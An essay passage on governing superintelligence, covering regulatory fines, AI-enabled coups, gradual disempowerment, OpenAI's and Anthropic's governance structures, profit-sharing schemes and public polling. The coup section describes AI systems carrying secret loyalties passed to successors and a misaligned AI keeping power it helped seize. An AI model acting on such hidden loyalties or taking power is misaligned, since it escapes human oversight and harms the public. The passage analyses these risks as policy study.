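California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in revenue every six and a half minutes in October. At that rate of revenue, the European maximum would be about $2.4 billion, or 11 days' revenue. In the two-lab game, if a catastrophe means losing only the prize, a fine for being fast has to exceed 24.5, about a quarter of the prize, before being careful is the better choice whatever the other lab does. For a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, even the European fine is far too small. An order to withdraw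 a model could be a much stronger threat.

Governments can also postpone AI rules before any company has had to follow them. In July 2026, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Those rules mainly cover uses such as hiring, so the delay has little direct effect on superintelligence.

A federal law could bind every American lab, which would remove much of the disadvantage a lab faces if it alone is careful. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled but could move in the new Congress. Amodei's proposals for such a law have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

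## Who would control it, and who has agreed to the risk?

Even a superintelligence that always obeyed orders would have to take them from somebody. If those people wanted to take over a country, a system aligned in the ordinary sense would help them. Developers could train it to refuse harmful orders, but somebody would have to decide which orders are harmful. A law that made every lab equally careful would not settle that question.

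### Seizing power

Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Until now, plotters have needed help from many people who could refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each is independently 99.9% likely to cooperate. The chance that all of them cooperate is 37%. If AI systems replace most of these people and the plot needs just ten, the chance is 99%.

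Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or a company replaces soldiers and staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Someone gives AI systems a secret loyalty, which they pass on to the successors they help to build.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Auditors would struggle to find a secret loyalty in a model, since nobody can yet verify a model's goals. Caution could also lead to exclusive access, because a lab that withholds a dangerous model from the public keeps it from criminals but leaves it available to the lab's own leaders and chosen customers.

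The main objection is that a plotter would have to trust the AI to hand over the power it had seized. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a misaligned system could easily keep that power, because the plotter would have few people left to help control it. This should make sensible plotters hesitate, but an overconfident one might still try, and a misaligned AI would then rule us instead. Progress on alignment also makes a coup less risky for the plotter. Developers would therefore have to train systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own leaders, and let outsiders check this.

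### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Some of our influence is deliberate, such as voting or boycotting a company, but much of it comes from being useful. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so businesses mostly make what workers want to buy.

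If AI did people's jobs more cheaply than they could, workers would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to serve them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen without a plot or a misaligned AI, because a company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. Even managers who disliked the trend would follow it.

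Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive all the income at first, but the economy then grows 20% a year while their incomes grow 3%. After 20 years, they would be 80% richer but receive less than 5% of all income. Many might not notice this relative loss of influence, because their lives would be improving. The loss becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for things they need. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy, people could afford only about a twentieth as much land as before.

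*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a serious weakness, because voters who lost their jobs could elect governments that restrict AI, and local opposition has already helped to stop some American data centres. But people can interrupt progress only while they still have leverage, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

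Oil-rich states offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a change in where the government's money comes from. However, Norway still needs its people to work, which would not be true of a country with a fully automated economy.

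### What OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company's main duty is to humanity and promises not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

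A company's legal structure gives outsiders more to enforce. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its first restructuring proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control, and set out its commitments in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Anthropic instead divides power between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company.

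| | OpenAI (October 2025 terms) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders normally choose the rest |
| Who can overrule executives on a release | The foundation's safety committee, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits | The board, most of whose members the trust can replace |
| What directors do when profit and safety conflict | They may consider only the mission | They must balance shareholders' money, the people affected and the mission |
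| What the overseers stand to lose | The foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion | Nothing |
| Who can end or override the arrangement | The foundation's board, after 21 days' notice to California | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

OpenAI's rule about safety is stricter on paper. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. However, the rule covers only "safety and security", which the memorandum doesn't define, so the directors might treat a government's offer to pay for exclusive use of a superintelligence as an ordinary business decision.

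The foundation may also be reluctant to use its powers. The memorandum requires only two of the foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board. The others can sit on both boards, so they might have to overrule decisions they had already approved. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, so the foundation would lose about $13 billion if a delay reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth.

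Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control is "illusory", because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, in November 2023, when its board used its legal authority to fire Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

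Anthropic's trustees might face a similar revolt. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, so it would have to appoint directors who would. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

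The founders' power comes from a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder can keep a say in how that share votes even after giving away 98% of their other shares. If the founders can't agree, the share follows the votes of public shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, and the trust then becomes more important.

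An empty board seat could change who wins a dispute at Anthropic. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in early October, before Anthropic's shares were on sale to the public, that the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The trust's three directors could therefore tie with the other three, and the chief executive could break the tie.

The agreement that governs the trust is not public. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company can enforce the agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes this as a reason for concern. This enforcement arrangement leaves out the public. OpenAI's memorandum is better in this respect because an elected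 official can take the company to court over it.

Anthropic tells investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain if the company gives up profit for safety, but it doesn't require the company to do so.

### Personal and public control

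Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone a superintelligence of their own. His July 2025 letter contrasts this with a central system that does all valuable work while humanity lives on "a dole of its output". He is right that this is a problem, because people who depend on payments they can't demand have little power. But even if people used their assistants for their own purposes, Meta could change the behaviour of any that ran in its data centres, raise their price or switch them off. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, and no foundation or trust can overrule him, so if profit conflicted with his promise, he would decide whether to keep the promise.

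People would have more control if they could run the system on their own computers, but then nobody could easily stop them from misusing it. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, about 8,200 people would have a superintelligence to help them. Power would also remain unequal, since someone with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many copies.

Governments could own superintelligence instead. In a democracy, voters could replace the people in charge, and there would be no shareholders seeking profit. But the government would also command the army and the police, which would make the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe easier. An international project, perhaps like the European physics laboratory CERN, would be harder for one leader to take over, because several governments would have to agree on important decisions.

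The main conflict in such a project would probably be between the mission and national advantage. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it let the United States keep its bombs until controls were in place. The country that leads in AI would likewise have reason to keep its lead until controls were in place.

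### Sharing the gains

OpenAI ended its first plan for sharing enormous profits before it had made any. From 2019, it capped its earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps was to go to its nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares, so the nonprofit foundation now gains only in proportion to its stake. The foundation has committed an initial $25 billion.

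Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which amounts to another 8% of the company based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the listing, these shares would together be worth nearly $200 billion, a huge sum for charity but only about $24 for each person on Earth.

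Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in 2020, the "windfall clause". AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company has promised half its profit above that threshold. If it made a $5 trillion profit in a year, it would owe $1.9 trillion, or about $230 per person worldwide.

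The promise costs a company nothing unless the company becomes extraordinarily rich, so companies should find it fairly easy to make. But a company could keep its profits below the threshold by spending more on chips, or renegotiate before the money arrived, as OpenAI did with its caps. A company that controlled a superintelligence might also be too powerful for a court to overrule. A tax would be harder to renegotiate, but the company's home government would collect it and might not share it with other countries. Under either scheme, people could receive a good income and still have no say in what the superintelligence did.

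### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that most Americans favor caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But the 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable, so it doesn't show that most Americans want a permanent ban like the one in Sanders's bill.

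In spring 2025, the polling company Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose rules and 9% chose speed. The question was about AI in general rather than superintelligence, and someone can want safety rules without wanting companies to stop development.

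Support for the same proposal can also vary with the wording of the question. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the polling company YouGov found between 58% and 61% of Americans in favour, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed about 2,400 Americans using more neutral wording and estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

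None of these questions was about how much risk of extinction people would accept for a cure for cancer or an extra decade of life, which is the choice supporters of faster development say we face. The polls predate the incidents of 2026, and they surveyed Americans, who are only about 4% of humanity.

### Whether anyone may impose the risk

Requiring people's permission for every risk to their lives would forbid driving, so the simplest argument from consent, that such permission is always needed, can't be right. We let people drive partly because the risk to each pedestrian is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, elected governments make the rules, and drivers have to pay for the harm they cause.

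Building superintelligence does badly on all four counts. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial risks, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year as about the highest risk an industry should impose on a member of the public. A 10% chance of extinction spread over ten years is about 1% a year, or 100 times that limit. The companies have made only limited promises to share the benefits, few laws restrict what they build, and nobody could pay or receive compensation after human extinction.

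People who favour building superintelligence quickly reply that nobody agreed to the deaths that delay would allow, either. Most of us think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is a reason for a company to be cautious about what it builds.

This distinction is less helpful to supporters of a ban. A government that forbids other people to develop a possible cure is more like someone who stops a lifeguard from reaching a drowning swimmer than someone who merely fails to help. Stopping the lifeguard could be right if his boat might kill everyone on the beach, but it would require good evidence of that danger. The argument that delay causes deaths is therefore stronger against a ban than against a company's own restraint.

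Nobody can get 8.2 billion people to agree to either course, and young children and future generations can't consent. The best substitute is probably a decision by institutions that answer to the people at risk. American voters elected a president who wants to encourage superintelligence, but they chose him for many reasons and can't consent for the rest of the world. A treaty would represent more people, though not all the governments that signed it would be democratic.

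Such institutions might still decide to take the risk, especially if many voters were old or ill. But voters would need to know how large the danger is and who would share the benefits. At present, the companies control much of the evidence about the danger and most of the decisions about who would benefit.
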